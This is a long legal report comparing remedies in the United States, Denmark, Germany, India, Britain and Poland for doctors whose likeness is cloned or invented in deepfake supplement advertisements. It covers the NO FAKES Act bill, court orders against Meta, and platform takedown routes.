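The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the best-known federal deepfake law, will not help the surgeon unless the fake is sexual. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn'* describes the original bill, which proposed to criminalise publishing sexually exploitative images without consent, including deepfakes, and to require social media companies to set up a notice-and-takedown process. President Trump signed the act in May 2025.

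Since May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person it depicts, and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that do not comply. A fake of a doctor recommending a cream is not an intimate image, so Meta had no such deadline during the eleven days that David Amron's web developer spent reporting fakes to it.

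### New York's disclosure law covers people who do not exist

New York's law on AI in advertising took effect in June 2026. An advertiser who knows that an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer" must disclose this conspicuously. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

A synthetic performer is a figure made with AI or similar software that seems to be a human performer but is not recognisable as any identifiable real one. The law could therefore apply to the "gynecologist" that ESET's researchers traced to an avatar app's stock library. It does not apply to a recognisable clone of the surgeon, who has to use the older Sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law. This division makes some sense, since an advertiser who labelled her cloned face "made with AI" would still be using it without her consent.

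### California's law on AI that poses as a clinician

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends the state's bans on falsely claiming a health care licence to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. These companies may not use titles or phrases in a system or its advertising that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice. The boards that license health professionals can enforce the law, and each prohibited use counts as a separate violation.

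Legislators were mainly concerned with chatbots that present themselves as doctors or nurses. The law fits an advertisement for capsules less well, because the seller is offering a product, not medical advice from an AI system. A board might still argue that an AI-generated doctor in the advertisement is giving such advice. The law is most useful against invented doctors, because no real doctor exists who could sue. An impersonated surgeon can use it to file a complaint but not to recover damages.

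### What right would the NO FAKES Act create?

Senators Chris Coons (Democrat, Delaware) and Marsha Blackburn (Republican, Tennessee) introduced the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act with 14 other senators on May 20, 2026. The Judiciary Committee later replaced the whole text. The revised version, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give every individual a federal right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. The surgeon would not have to be famous, and the person who published the replica would not have to be selling anything. She would have three years to sue from the date she discovered, or should have discovered, the violation, compared with two years in California and one in New York.

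The bill defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person. It must show a performance that never took place, or a real one whose fundamental character has been materially altered. In the lipedema advertisement, the AI-generated likeness of Karen Herbst clearly fits this definition. The genuine footage of Amron might not, because nobody generated a new image of him, even though the editing changed what he seemed to be recommending.

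The definition also excludes sampling and remixing that the copyright holder has authorised, which leaves a gap for footage that someone else owns. If a production company owned the surgeon's lecture and licensed it to a supplement seller, the seller could argue that its re-edited version was not a digital replica. The deepfakes that Jennifer Rothman calls "deceptively-authorized" could therefore remain a problem.

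The bill partly addresses Rothman's other worry, that companies will acquire broad rights over people's replicas. A living person could license the right but not sell it outright, and creditors could not take it in bankruptcy. A licence could last no more than ten years and would need a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The committee's version also requires living adults to sign for themselves, whereas the original let a representative sign. However, a replica made under a licence could stay in use after the licence expired, as long as the use followed the licence's terms. A surgeon who let her clinic clone her for its marketing might keep appearing in its videos after she left for a competitor.

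If an invented doctor resembles a real one by accident, the real doctor could sue under the bill only if she had achieved public recognition and her likeness had commercial value. This is one of the few places where the bill gives a well-known television doctor more protection than a local surgeon. A scammer who deliberately cloned the surgeon could not use the defence of accidental resemblance, and a disclaimer calling the resemblance coincidental would not count as evidence for it.

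### What would a defendant have to know?

The surgeon would have to prove that the seller actually knew the advertisement contained an unauthorised replica, or deliberately avoided finding out. That is easy to prove against the person who cloned her, but harder against a supplement manufacturer whose affiliate made the advertisement. The manufacturer could also escape liability by removing the advertisement as soon as feasible after learning about it, if it was able to. The bill therefore does little about companies that profit from affiliates' fakes without checking them closely, unless a court finds that they deliberately avoided learning about the fakes.

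Under the text of the NO FAKES bill, a platform such as Facebook counts as knowing that a replica was unauthorised only if it has received a valid notice or a court order about the material, or deliberately avoided receiving one. Newspaper reports about a wave of fake doctors would not be enough, nor would a complaint sent through the wrong channel, so a professional's first step would be to find the agent the platform has registered to receive notices. The summary from Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, leaves out these conditions and refers simply to "knowledge".

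The bill would count as an intellectual property law under Section 230, so the surgeon could sue Facebook under the new right without first having to establish that the claim falls within Section 230's exception for intellectual property. Courts are divided on whether state right-of-publicity claims fall within that exception.

### How would notice and takedown work?

The surgeon would send the platform's agent a signed notice that identified her, the fake and where to find it. She would have to state in good faith that the fake was unauthorised and that none of the bill's exceptions applied. The platform would then have to remove it "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible", but the bill sets no limit in hours. Search engines that had registered an agent would have to remove links to the fake after a valid notice.

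Sites that mainly host users' uploads, such as Facebook and TikTok, would also have to look for further copies using a *digital fingerprint*, an identifier computed from a file so that software can recognise the same file again. This stay-down duty would apply only to copies uploaded after the platform has processed the notice, so each copy already online would need its own notice.

The fingerprint also has to be unique to a specific piece of material, and the platform chooses the technology. One permitted method is a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if even one pixel changes, so a scammer could defeat it by trimming a second from the video or changing the border. Better matching software can recognise an edited copy, but the bill does not require platforms to use it and expressly excludes any general duty to monitor. In Amron's case, the bill would have stopped exact copies,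 but his web developer would still have had to report most of the others.

### The counter-notice

Earlier drafts gave uploaders no way to contest the removal of their posts, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The 2026 bill adds a counter-notice modelled on the one in American copyright law. In it, the uploader can state that the material is not a digital replica, that the use was authorised, or that an exception applies.

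To file a counter-notice, the uploader must sign in front of a notary, provide an address, phone number and email, and agree to accept legal papers and the authority of an American court. The platform sends the counter-notice to the person who complained and may restore the material after at least 14 days, unless that person sues first. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that a knowingly false counter-notice carries a penalty of $25,000, or actual damages plus legal fees if these are higher.

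Few sellers of fake cures are likely to visit a notary and give their address to the doctor they have cloned. If one did, the surgeon would have the name she needed to sue. The procedure is more likely to matter to honest users, such as a comedian who has made an AI parody of a politician.

The surgeon would face the same $25,000 penalty for a knowingly false complaint. A complaint would also count as knowingly false if the person making it had not considered in good faith whether an exception applied. This should not worry someone reporting an advertisement for capsules, but a doctor who reported a patient's satirical video without considering the exception for satire could owe the patient money.

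### A quicker way to get a name

The NO FAKES Act would let the surgeon request a subpoena from the clerk of any federal district court instead of filing a John Doe suit. She would submit a copy of her takedown notice, a draft subpoena, and a sworn statement that she wanted the name only to protect her rights. If the papers were in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena. Copyright owners can already use a similar procedure.

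This would save the cost of a lawsuit that might achieve nothing. But the subpoena could go only to an online service provider, and only for information it has. It generally wouldn't cover a bank or payment company, even though their records may be the best evidence of who received the buyers' money. If someone registered a disposable account under a false name, the subpoena would still produce that false name. The procedure also skips the step in which a judge would normally check whether the claim had any substance before an anonymous speaker was identified.

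### What would a violation cost?

The U.S. Senate text gives a successful plaintiff either a fixed sum or her actual damages plus the defendant's profits, whichever is greater. The fixed sum depends on who the defendant is:

| Defendant | Fixed sum |
|---|---|
| An individual, such as an affiliate working alone | $5,000 for each work containing the replica |
| A company that is not an online service, such as a supplement manufacturer | $25,000 for each work |
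| A platform that made a good-faith effort to follow the rules | $25,000 for each work |
| A platform that made no such effort | $5,000 for each display, copy, transmission or instance, up to $750,000 for each work |

If the capsule company ran three different fake videos of the surgeon and a court treated each as a separate work, she could claim $75,000, compared with a likely single minimum of $750 in California. If she could prove that the company had made a $100,000 profit from her likeness, she would claim that instead. The fixed sum would help most when the seller never came to court or had no usable accounts. The court could add punitive damages for wilful violations.

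The rule on legal fees is also better for her than California's. The court would have to award her reasonable fees if she won, but she would pay the defendant's fees only if she had not sued in good faith. A lawyer might therefore take a case that would be too risky under section 3344.

A platform that made no good-faith effort would owe more for each copy, up to a cap of $750,000. Forty copies of one video would cost it $200,000, and 150 copies would reach the cap. The bill lists displays and transmissions as well as copies, so if courts counted every time the platform showed the video to a user, 150 views could also reach the cap.

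Large platforms could usually avoid the highest figure by registering an agent and making a good-faith effort to run the takedown system. A platform that removed the fake promptly after a valid notice, and met the bill's other conditions, would owe nothing. One that had registered an agent and reasonably believed that a video was not a digital replica would owe only actual damages, even if it was wrong. The $750,000 cap is therefore mainly a threat to sites that ignore the system, and $25,000 is the more realistic figure for a company like Meta that fails to remove a particular advertisement. A single claim would hardly matter to a company of that size, but thousands might.

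### Which uses would stay legal?

The bill exempts replicas used in genuine news reports, documentaries, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, as well as uses that are fleeting or negligible. A broadcaster could show the fake surgeon in a report on supplement scams. An advertisement could use a replica only to promote one of these exempt works. The documentary exemption generally does not apply if the replica creates the false impression that the person took part.

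None of this would protect the capsule advertisement. The fake Shaw appeared in what looked like a television interview, but the exemption covers only bona fide news. A disclaimer saying the video was AI-generated or unauthorised would not help the advertiser either, because the bill rules that out as a defence.

### What would happen to state laws?

The federal bill would preempt, or displace, state claims over digital replicas only "in an expressive work". It would preserve claims that existed under state statutes or common law on January 2, 2025, as well as later state laws on sexually explicit and election-related replicas. Its preemption is therefore narrower than in the summary from Senator Blackburn's office, which lists "preempting future state laws regulating digital replicas" among the bill's effects.

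Tennessee's ELVIS Act and Illinois's amendment took effect before that date, so claims under them would survive, as would the older right-of-publicity claims. Utah's 2025 amendment and California's SB 1111 came later. Whether claims under them would survive depends on the meaning of "expressive work", which the bill does not define. Lawyers usually apply the term to works such as films, books and songs, as opposed to advertising. If courts read it that way, a surgeon could use the newer state laws against a supplement advertisement. The seller might argue that its video was an expressive work because it took the form of a talk show or a documentary. Even if that argument succeeded, a Californian could still sue under the common law and section 3344 as it stood in January 2025.

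### The free-speech objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill. Writing for the group in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas. At the committee vote, Republican senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment objections, and Democratic senator Alex Padilla pointed to the burden on platforms, according to *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* by the consultancy Cogent Strategies.

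Cruz later asked whether the bill might apply to satire from The Onion or the AI-generated images and videos that Trump shares on social media. Blackburn replied that the bill does not threaten free speech and is a tool against online scams that would clearly be illegal offline. The sponsors can also cite its exception for satire and its new counter-notice.

The exception protects a satirist who gets to court, but a platform must decide much earlier whether to remove a parody. It risks damages if it leaves up a replica that turns out to be illegal, and the bill imposes no comparable liability for removing a lawful parody. Once a complaint has succeeded, the parody stays down for at least two weeks, which can be too long for political satire during an election campaign. To get it back, its maker must find a notary and disclose an address.

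These objections are much weaker when the bill is applied to an advertisement that invents a doctor's endorsement. False commercial claims have little First Amendment protection, and a seller can say that a supplement works without impersonating a surgeon. Congress could meet many of the objections by limiting the bill to advertising and fraud. But musicians and actors want broader protection, and the entertainment industry has been central to the campaign for the bill.

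### Where the bill stands

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 18, 2026. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes the vote as part of wider efforts in Congress on children's online safety. The vote was unanimous, according to the law firm CMS, which expected the bill to join a package with the Kids Online Safety Act and the App Store Accountability Act. In her office's statement after the vote, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, Senator Blackburn said that AI should not "give scammers and online predators a free pass".

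The package stalled over the summer. On September 30 Blackburn tried to pass the NO FAKES Act on its own by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips a formal vote but fails if a single senator objects. Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, blocked it. He told Blackburn he was happy to work with her, "but at least as of now, I object", according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. Coons called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", after hearings, technical advice and committee revisions.

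The dispute is partly about a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for five years, which Cruz and Blackburn fell out over in 2025. In the summer of 2026, according to Raw Story, Cruz told Trump in the Oval Office that Blackburn's wider package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate.

A bill can still pass after an objection of this kind. Senator Cory Booker objected to Cruz's own TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2024, and it became law the next year. The Senate's leaders could also schedule an ordinary vote on the NO FAKES Act, but that takes floor time, and opponents could force the sponsors to find 60 votes. The House of Representatives would also have to pass it. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. If it became law, it would take effect 180 days later.

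### Denmark's copyright amendment

In 2025 the Danish government proposed adding a similar right to the Copyright Act. Under a new section 73a, anyone would need a person's consent to make available to the public a realistic digital imitation of that person's characteristics, including appearance and voice. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. A separate provision would protect performers against imitations of their performances.

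The draft set March 31, 2026 as the starting date. That date depended on Parliament, so a Danish professional should check the current Copyright Act before citing section 73a in a complaint.

A doctor in Copenhagen already has rights against a fake advertisement. Danish courts have long barred businesses from using a person's picture in advertising without consent. An identifiable face or voice is also personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. She can therefore demand that a business erase it, and she can claim compensation for harm, including distress.

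The amendment would give her a simpler argument. She would only have to show that the imitation was realistic, that it depicted her, and that somebody had published it without her consent. She would not need to prove that it damaged her reputation or that the publisher was advertising something. The draft makes exceptions for caricature, satire, parody and social criticism, but a supplement seller could hardly use them. Platform staff could also apply such a rule more easily than they could weigh privacy against free expression.

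The Danish draft would add less after the video was taken down. Unlike the NO FAKES Act, it sets no fixed minimum award and leaves compensation to the ordinary rules of Danish law. It also applies only in Denmark, so a seller abroad would be as hard to find and to make pay as before.

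## What have doctors won in German and Indian courts?

Two doctors outside the United States have won court orders over deepfake advertisements. Eckart von Hirschhausen, a German physician and television presenter, won an order against Meta in March 2025. Devi Prasad Shetty, an Indian heart surgeon, won a temporary order in November 2024 and a permanent injunction in October 2026. Both cases extended to the platforms that carried the fakes, but neither doctor received any money from them.

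### The German right of personality

In 1954 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, recognised a general right of personality, based on the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free personal development. Everyone has this right, so a doctor does not have to be famous or show that her identity has commercial value. She can demand that a violator stop, and can claim damages if the violator was at fault. A 1907 statute also requires her consent before anyone publishes a recognisable picture of her. Its exceptions are mainly for news and seldom cover advertising.

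German courts dealt with invented statements long before deepfakes. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld an award of 15,000 marks to Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, over a magazine interview she had never given.

A doctor whose likeness has been cloned usually doesn't know who made the fake, so German courts also allow claims against an *indirect interferer*, someone who contributes to a violation without committing it. A platform becomes one if it learns of a specific violation and then fails to take reasonable steps against it. The doctor can then get an injunction against the platform, but generally not damages.

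### Hirschhausen against Meta

The fake video of Hirschhausen advertised a weight-loss product. According to heise's *Doctor wins in court*, the clip spread quickly, and people posted it many times. Meta removed the video that Hirschhausen reported.

A nearly identical video appeared soon after. It had a different headline and a slightly altered presentation, according to *Host provider must block deepfake video*, the law firm MTR Legal's account of the case. Meta deleted this one too, but only after Hirschhausen reported it separately. He then applied for a preliminary injunction to make Meta keep such videos off its platform.

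The Frankfurt Regional Court refused on November 29, 2024, because it did not think Meta had a continuing obligation. Hirschhausen appealed, and the Higher Regional Court of Frankfurt partly reversed the decision on March 4, 2025.

The appeal judges refused an injunction over the first video because Meta had not known about it before Hirschhausen's report, and the law did not require Meta to check users' uploads in advance. But they held that the report gave Meta notice of a specific violation, so Meta should have blocked the second video when it appeared, without waiting for another report.

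The order extends to content that is "semantically identical" to what the doctor reported. SKW Schwarz, the law firm that represented Hirschhausen, says this covers posts with the same text and image but a different resolution, size, crop, colour filter or frame. It also covers posts with changed typographic symbols or an added caption, as long as the overall meaning stays the same.

This stay-down duty is much broader than the one in the NO FAKES Act, under which a platform could let a cropped copy through. The Frankfurt court treats that copy as the same violation. But its definition still depends on the particular message, so if scammers wrote a new script in which the same clone recommended blood-pressure drops, Hirschhausen would probably have to report that video before the platform had to remove it.

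Hirschhausen won in expedited proceedings, where judges can order someone to stop doing something but do not award damages. SKW Schwarz, which called the decision a "fantastic milestone", went further than the ruling when it said that victims could now also sue platforms for damages and perhaps compensation. The same appeal court had also refused compensation in an earlier case against Meta, even though Meta had failed to delete illegal posts that it knew about.

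Meta could not appeal against the order, but it could still demand full proceedings on the same dispute, as any defendant can after a German preliminary injunction. If Meta disobeys the order, a court can fine it up to €250,000 for each violation, but the money goes to the state.

### Where the stay-down duty came from

The earlier case concerned Renate Künast, a Green politician and former agriculture minister. On a television panel in 2010, the author Thilo Sarrazin misstated the surname of another guest, Aygül Özkan. Künast told him that integration begins with him, as a German, remembering Özkan's name. By 2015 Facebook users were sharing a picture of Künast that misquoted her as saying, "Integration starts with you, as a German, learning Turkish".

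Künast reported several copies, and Meta deleted them. Many others stayed up under different web addresses, some with insults in the caption. She sued in April 2021 with the support of HateAid, a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse. *Künast-Klage gegen Meta* (Nicolaus, 2026) quotes her argument that a private person cannot hire 30 people to search the world for equivalent posts.

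The Frankfurt Regional Court agreed with her in April 2022. It ordered Meta to find and delete every variant without asking her for each web address, and awarded her €10,000. According to HateAid (2025), Meta had argued that it lacked the technical means and that victims should search for the posts and report them.

On January 25, 2024, the Higher Regional Court upheld the duty to search but cancelled the €10,000 in compensation. Heuking's *Facebook's obligation to review content of similar meaning* (2024), a law firm's commentary, explains that the judges held Meta partly responsible for the violation but did not consider it serious enough for compensation. HateAid (2024) welcomed the court's finding that only the platform can locate such posts effectively and remove them promptly.

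EU law forbids governments to make platforms monitor everything users post. In 2019 the EU Court of Justice nevertheless allowed courts to order the removal of content equivalent to something already found illegal, if the platform does not have to make an independent assessment. The Frankfurt judges went further and said that a person at Meta might sometimes have to look at a post and decide whether it means the same thing.

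Heuking argued in May 2024 that this is consistent with the 2019 ruling, because the EU Court expected software to find the posts but not to understand them, and software could not recognise irony. AI models have since become much better at comparing what texts and videos mean, which weakens Meta's technical objection more than it helps Heuking's argument for human review.

Meta also objected on free speech grounds. Etteldorf (2025) reports in *Federal Supreme Court suspends proceedings on social networks' liability for memes* that the company called "similar in essence" too vague and argued that filtering on this basis would remove lawful posts. This could happen with deepfakes too. If Hirschhausen posted the fake video to warn his followers, or a fact-checker used it in a report, a program looking for copies might delete those posts. That risk is a reason for Meta to have someone check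 doubtful matches, but it hardly justifies leaving up a second advertisement that differs only in its headline.

Other courts have begun to apply the duty to related problems. In *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag gegen Hostprovider wegen eines Fakeprofils* (2026), an urgent case about a fake profile, Munich's higher regional court (OLG München) held that a platform can be required to prevent essentially identical fake accounts after one proper complaint. It found that the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, still allows this. A doctor could use the ruling against scammers who open a new account in her name each time a platform closes the last one.

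### The Federal Court of Justice has not decided

Because the Künast case raised a question of general importance, the Frankfurt judges allowed Meta to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. That court heard the case in February 2025 but suspended it pending an EU Court ruling on a Romanian online marketplace's responsibility for personal data in a fake advertisement. That ruling came in December 2025. Loschelder's *EuGH* (2026), a law firm newsletter, predicts that it will lead the German judges to consider similar responsibility for Meta, but cautions that a social network differs from a marketplace.

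On October 27, 2026 the Federal Court of Justice suspended the case again and sent the EU Court its own questions on six points. *Rechtsstreit zwischen Künast und Facebook*, an AFP report published by Unternehmen-Heute, describes several of them. The German judges asked whether a social network's operator is fully responsible under data protection law for what users post, and whether it can still rely on the EU rules that shield hosting services from liability. They also asked whether a platform may rely on software alone to look for similar content or must also have staff assess some posts.

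Such references usually take more than a year, and the case must then return to Germany. Künast has already been in court for five and a half years over one sentence.

Hirschhausen keeps his order in the meantime, and other German doctors can cite it. Their position would weaken if the EU Court decided that platforms need only use software, because Meta could then ignore variants that its software missed. A finding that Meta is responsible under data protection law could give them a claim for compensation against the platform, which they do not have now. Künast's lawyer, Chan-jo Jun, told Nicolaus that an EU decision would carry much more weight than a German one, because courts in other member states would follow it.

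### Shetty against anonymous pages

Devi Prasad Shetty is a heart surgeon who founded the Narayana Health hospital group and appeared in the Netflix documentary series *The Surgeon's Cut*. In 2024 he and his company, Narayana Hrudayalaya, sued over Facebook and YouTube videos that used him to promote health products and unverified health tips. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that this was the first such case brought by a doctor.

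The Delhi High Court's interim order in *Dr Devi Prasad Shetty & Anr. versus Medicine Me & Ors* (2024) records the argument by Shetty's lawyers that the defendants had distorted and doctored excerpts from his earlier videos. The judge barred the defendants from exploiting his name, image or videos in any way, "including" with AI or deepfake technology, so she did not need to decide which videos contained a computer-made likeness and which contained re-edited footage. In Delhi, David Amron, whose genuine footage scammers re-edited, would not have had to show that the result met the definition of a digital replica.

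Three of the defendants were Facebook pages. One was called Medicine Me, another had a Hindi name that advertised important information for people with high blood pressure, and the third was apparently about nightlife in Milan. Somebody may well have bought or hijacked the nightlife page, since it was advertising remedies under a heart surgeon's name. Five more defendants ran YouTube channels. Shetty also sued Meta, Google, two government departments and "Ashok Kumar", the name Indian courts use for an unidentified defendant, like John Doe in the United States.

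### The two legal grounds

India has no statute on personality rights. Naik Naik's *Personality Rights For All* (2024), a law firm's note on the case, explains that judges have developed them from the constitutional right to privacy. Shetty's lawyers relied on a two-part test that the Delhi High Court had used in a 2012 case about a jeweller that put the actors Amitabh and Jaya Bachchan on its billboards without permission. The plaintiff must have an enforceable right in his identity, and people must be able to recognise him in the defendant's material.

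The second part was easy to show, since the videos worked only if viewers recognised Shetty. On the first, his lawyers argued that he was a "celebrity" in his own right, citing his honours, his interviews, the Netflix series, his role on a state Covid task force and a US patent. The court recorded this as the lawyers' submission and then found, without discussing fame further, that Shetty had a good enough case for a temporary injunction. Naik Naik's headline, which says that the court qualified a doctor as a celebrity, overstates the order.

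The company claimed infringement of its registered trademarks, "Narayana Health" and "Narayana Hrudayalaya". A hospital can make this claim without having a famous doctor, but only if the fake misuses its name or logo. Guy's and St Thomas', the London hospital whose logo appeared behind AI-generated medics, has a similar argument under British trademark law. Trademark law would not have helped Hirschhausen if the scammers had used only his face and voice.

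### What the Delhi court ordered

The judge issued the temporary injunction on November 28, 2024, on the same day that she registered the suit. She excused Shetty from notifying the three Facebook pages in advance and from attempting mediation. Besides barring the defendants from using his identity and the company's trademarks, she gave four instructions:

- Meta had to take down the listed posts of the three Facebook pages, and disclose any names, addresses, email addresses and phone numbers it held for their operators.
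- Google had to do the same for the five YouTube channels.
- If Shetty found more fakes while the suit was pending, he could ask Meta or Google to remove them, and could return to court if either company had doubts.
- The two government departments had to tell internet providers to block any websites that the parties identified during the case as violating the plaintiffs' rights.

One defendant, the operator of a YouTube travel channel, responded at once. The operator's lawyer promised at the hearing to remove the videos and not upload them again. The judge held the operator to that promise.

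The disclosure order gave Shetty far too little information to sue anyone for money, and may have given him none. The Delhi High Court's final judgment, *Dr Devi Prasad Shetty & Anr vs Medicine Me & Ors* (2026), lists a person's name but no address for each of the three Facebook pages. Those names could be false or belong to people whose accounts had been hijacked. For two of the YouTube channels, the only address listed is Google's own in California.

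On October 5, 2026, Shetty's lawyer told the court that his clients were not seeking damages or costs at that stage, and asked the judge to end the case on that basis. The plaintiffs had originally asked for damages, but to get them they would have had to prove their losses at a trial against people they could not find, so they probably gave up little by dropping the claim. Dropping it also let the judge close the case with a permanent injunction and no trial.

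### How the two results compare

| | Hirschhausen | Shetty |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Lost in November 2024, won on appeal just over three months later | Temporary order on the day the court registered the suit, permanent order 22 months later |
| Money | No damages | Sought no damages or costs in the end |
| Who must obey | Meta | The page and channel operators, with separate instructions to Meta, Google and two government departments |
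| New copies | Meta must find equivalent copies of the reported video | Under the temporary order, Shetty had to find and report them |

Shetty got help sooner and from more companies. Hirschhausen's order against Meta doesn't cover copies on YouTube, so he would have to notify Google separately and perhaps sue it as well. But where his order applies, it protects him better than Shetty's does. Shetty had to keep looking for new fakes himself, as Amron's web developer did, although the court order meant he could expect a quicker response when he reported them. He could use the temporary order this way only while the suit was pending. After October 2026, he could do so only if the final order renewed that provision.

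Neither doctor appears to have disclosed what his case cost. In Germany the losing side normally pays the winner's lawyers according to a statutory scale, and judges usually divide the costs when each side wins in part. Künast had HateAid's support, and Shetty sued together with a publicly listed hospital company. A doctor without such backing would need to think hard about paying for a first-instance case and an appeal, as Hirschhausen had to.

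Nobody seems to have counted the fakes of either man before and after his court order, so it is unclear whether there are fewer now. The orders did not identify or punish the people who cloned Hirschhausen, and most of the anonymous operators in Shetty's case faced little risk of punishment by the Delhi court. Scammers can also switch to cloning another doctor, which would help Shetty but not patients.

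### Regulation by injunction

Shetty's case is one of many in Delhi. The television journalist Rajat Sharma obtained a permanent order against deepfakes (Thyagarajan, *Delhi High Court bars misuse of AI deepfakes*). In October 2026 the Delhi High Court protected Kangana Ranaut, an actor and member of parliament, against deepfakes and false quotes (Thapliyal, *Delhi High Court Protects Actor And BJP MP Kangana Ranaut's Personality Rights*, 2026). The next month it protected Kriti Sanon, another film actor, against sexually explicit AI content, impersonation and unauthorised merchandise (Deccan Chronicle, *Delhi High Court Protects Kriti Sanon's Personality Rights*, 2026).

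A common criticism is that Indian courts now regulate deepfakes by injunction. Parliament has not defined the right or its exceptions, so judges do it one plaintiff at a time, often after hearing only one side. In Shetty's case, for example, most of the reasoning in the interim order repeats what his lawyers said. The order bars the defendants from using any aspect of his persona for "any commercial and/or personal gain", and makes no exception for news, criticism or satire. Read literally, it could cover a YouTuber who earns advertising money from a video criticising Shetty's hospitals.

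Indian judges do recognise free-speech limits on the right of publicity when somebody argues for them. In 2023 the Delhi High Court refused to stop a fantasy sports company from using cricketers' names and statistics, and said that the right of publicity does not prevent satire, news or art. But an anonymous seller of blood-pressure remedies has no reason to argue for free speech in court. Platforms could do so, but they usually have more to lose by defying a judge than by removing a video.

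The court has also tried to reduce the number of these cases. In November 2025 a Delhi judge told lawyers for the actor Ajay Devgn that people should complain to the platform before asking for an urgent order. This is sensible for a single video, but it would have helped Shetty less, who also needed the operators' details and a way to deal with fakes on several sites.

The orders also favour famous doctors. A kidney specialist known only to her patients might fail the first part of the test because she has no proof of fame, such as a Netflix series, to show the judge. Scammers can still use her title and face just as effectively. She could sue for defamation or argue that the constitutional right to privacy belongs to everyone, and her hospital could bring a trademark claim if its name appeared in the video. But all of these claims require a lawyer in the Delhi High Court or another high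 court, and a well-known doctor has both a simpler claim and more money to pursue it.

German law does not have this rule about fame. A television doctor and a former minister established the stay-down duty there, but an unknown doctor can now rely on it too.

### What could a British doctor claim?

English law gives people no general right to control the use of their image. A British doctor would therefore use *passing off*, a claim against someone who misleads customers into thinking their goods are connected with another person's business. She must prove that she has goodwill (a reputation that attracts customers), that the advertisement falsely showed her approving the product, and that this damaged her.

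Doctors once did badly with such claims. In 1848 Sir James Clark, Queen Victoria's physician, could not get an injunction against a chemist who sold consumption pills under Clark's name. The judge saw no injury to Clark's business because Clark did not sell pills. Modern courts do not require the two sides to be in the same trade. In 1999 a radio station, Talk Radio, altered a photograph of the racing driver Eddie Irvine holding a mobile phone so that he seemed to be listening to a radio bearing the station's name. Irvine won his case, and in 2003 the Court of Appeal raised his damages from £2,000 to £25,000, the least he would have charged for a real endorsement.

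Irvine's case is close to a deepfake endorsement, and a surgeon with a private practice could rely on it. Her reputation attracts patients, and an advertisement for a useless cream could drive them away. A doctor who works only for the National Health Service would find it harder to show goodwill of her own. Someone known only in one town might also have to prove that enough of the advertisement's viewers recognised her.

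She does not need a reputation to use data protection law, which gives her much the same rights to erasure and compensation as a doctor in Copenhagen. But a business generally has a month to respond, by which time the campaign may be over, and an anonymous seller will not respond. A claim against Facebook would raise the same question of responsibility that the German judges have sent to the EU Court. British courts may take account of the EU Court's ruling but do not have to follow it.

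### Polish law on doctors in supplement advertisements

A Polish doctor has a personality claim much like the German one. The Civil Code protects a person's name and image among other "personal interests", and the Copyright Act requires consent before anyone distributes a person's image. She can ask a court to stop the advertisement, order a published apology, and award compensation to her or to a charity.

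Using a doctor in the advertisement may also be illegal, whether or not she agreed to it. Polish pharmaceutical law forbids advertisements to the public in which doctors, or people who appear to be doctors, present a medicine. Supplements count as food, so that ban does not cover them. But a 2006 EU regulation, which applies directly in Poland and every other member state, prohibits health claims for food that refer to an individual doctor's recommendation. Great Britain kept this rule when it left the EU.

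A doctor who reports a supplement advertisement to Poland's sanitary inspectorate, which supervises food, therefore does not have to prove that the video is a deepfake. The rule also covers invented doctors. She should still say clearly that she never took part, since a genuine endorsement would also be illegal and could get her into trouble.

Poland has also tried a quicker route through data protection. In August 2024 the head of its data protection office ordered Meta to stop showing false advertisements that used images of Rafał Brzoska, the founder of the parcel company InPost, and his wife, the television presenter Omenaa Mensah. The order lasted three months and applied only in Poland, because the Irish regulator is normally responsible for Meta. The couple obtained it without suing, but a doctor seeking a similar order would have to persuade the office that her case was just as urgent.

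## How do fakes get taken down, and how well does it work?

Eckart von Hirschhausen needed more than three months and an appeal to get his court order against Meta. Most professionals who find a fake of themselves will first report it to the platform, which is free and doesn't require a lawyer. The form they use matters because a platform may ignore one kind of report and act within hours on another.

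| Route | Who may file | What to send | Deadline | If the platform refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation report | Usually the person impersonated or a representative | A link to the account, often with proof of identity | None in most countries | Appeal to the platform |
| Advertisement report | Anyone who sees the advertisement | The advertisement or a link to it | None in most countries | Report it again or try another route |
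| YouTube privacy complaint | The person shown or a lawyer, but not an employer | A link, timestamps and a description | None | Go to court |
| US copyright notice | The owner of the footage or an agent | Details of the original and the copy, with a signed statement | "Expeditiously" | Sue the platform for infringement |
| Notice under the EU's Digital Services Act | Anyone | Reasons, exact location, name and email address | No fixed time | Complain to the platform, a dispute body or a regulator, or go to court |
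| Complaint under India's IT rules | The person shown or someone acting for them | Details of the content and the impersonation | Two hours | Appeal to a government committee or go to court |

### Impersonation reports

Platforms designed the impersonation report for accounts that pretend to be someone else, such as a fake profile in a doctor's name. It often does not suit a cloned endorsement, because the account that posts the endorsement can have any name.

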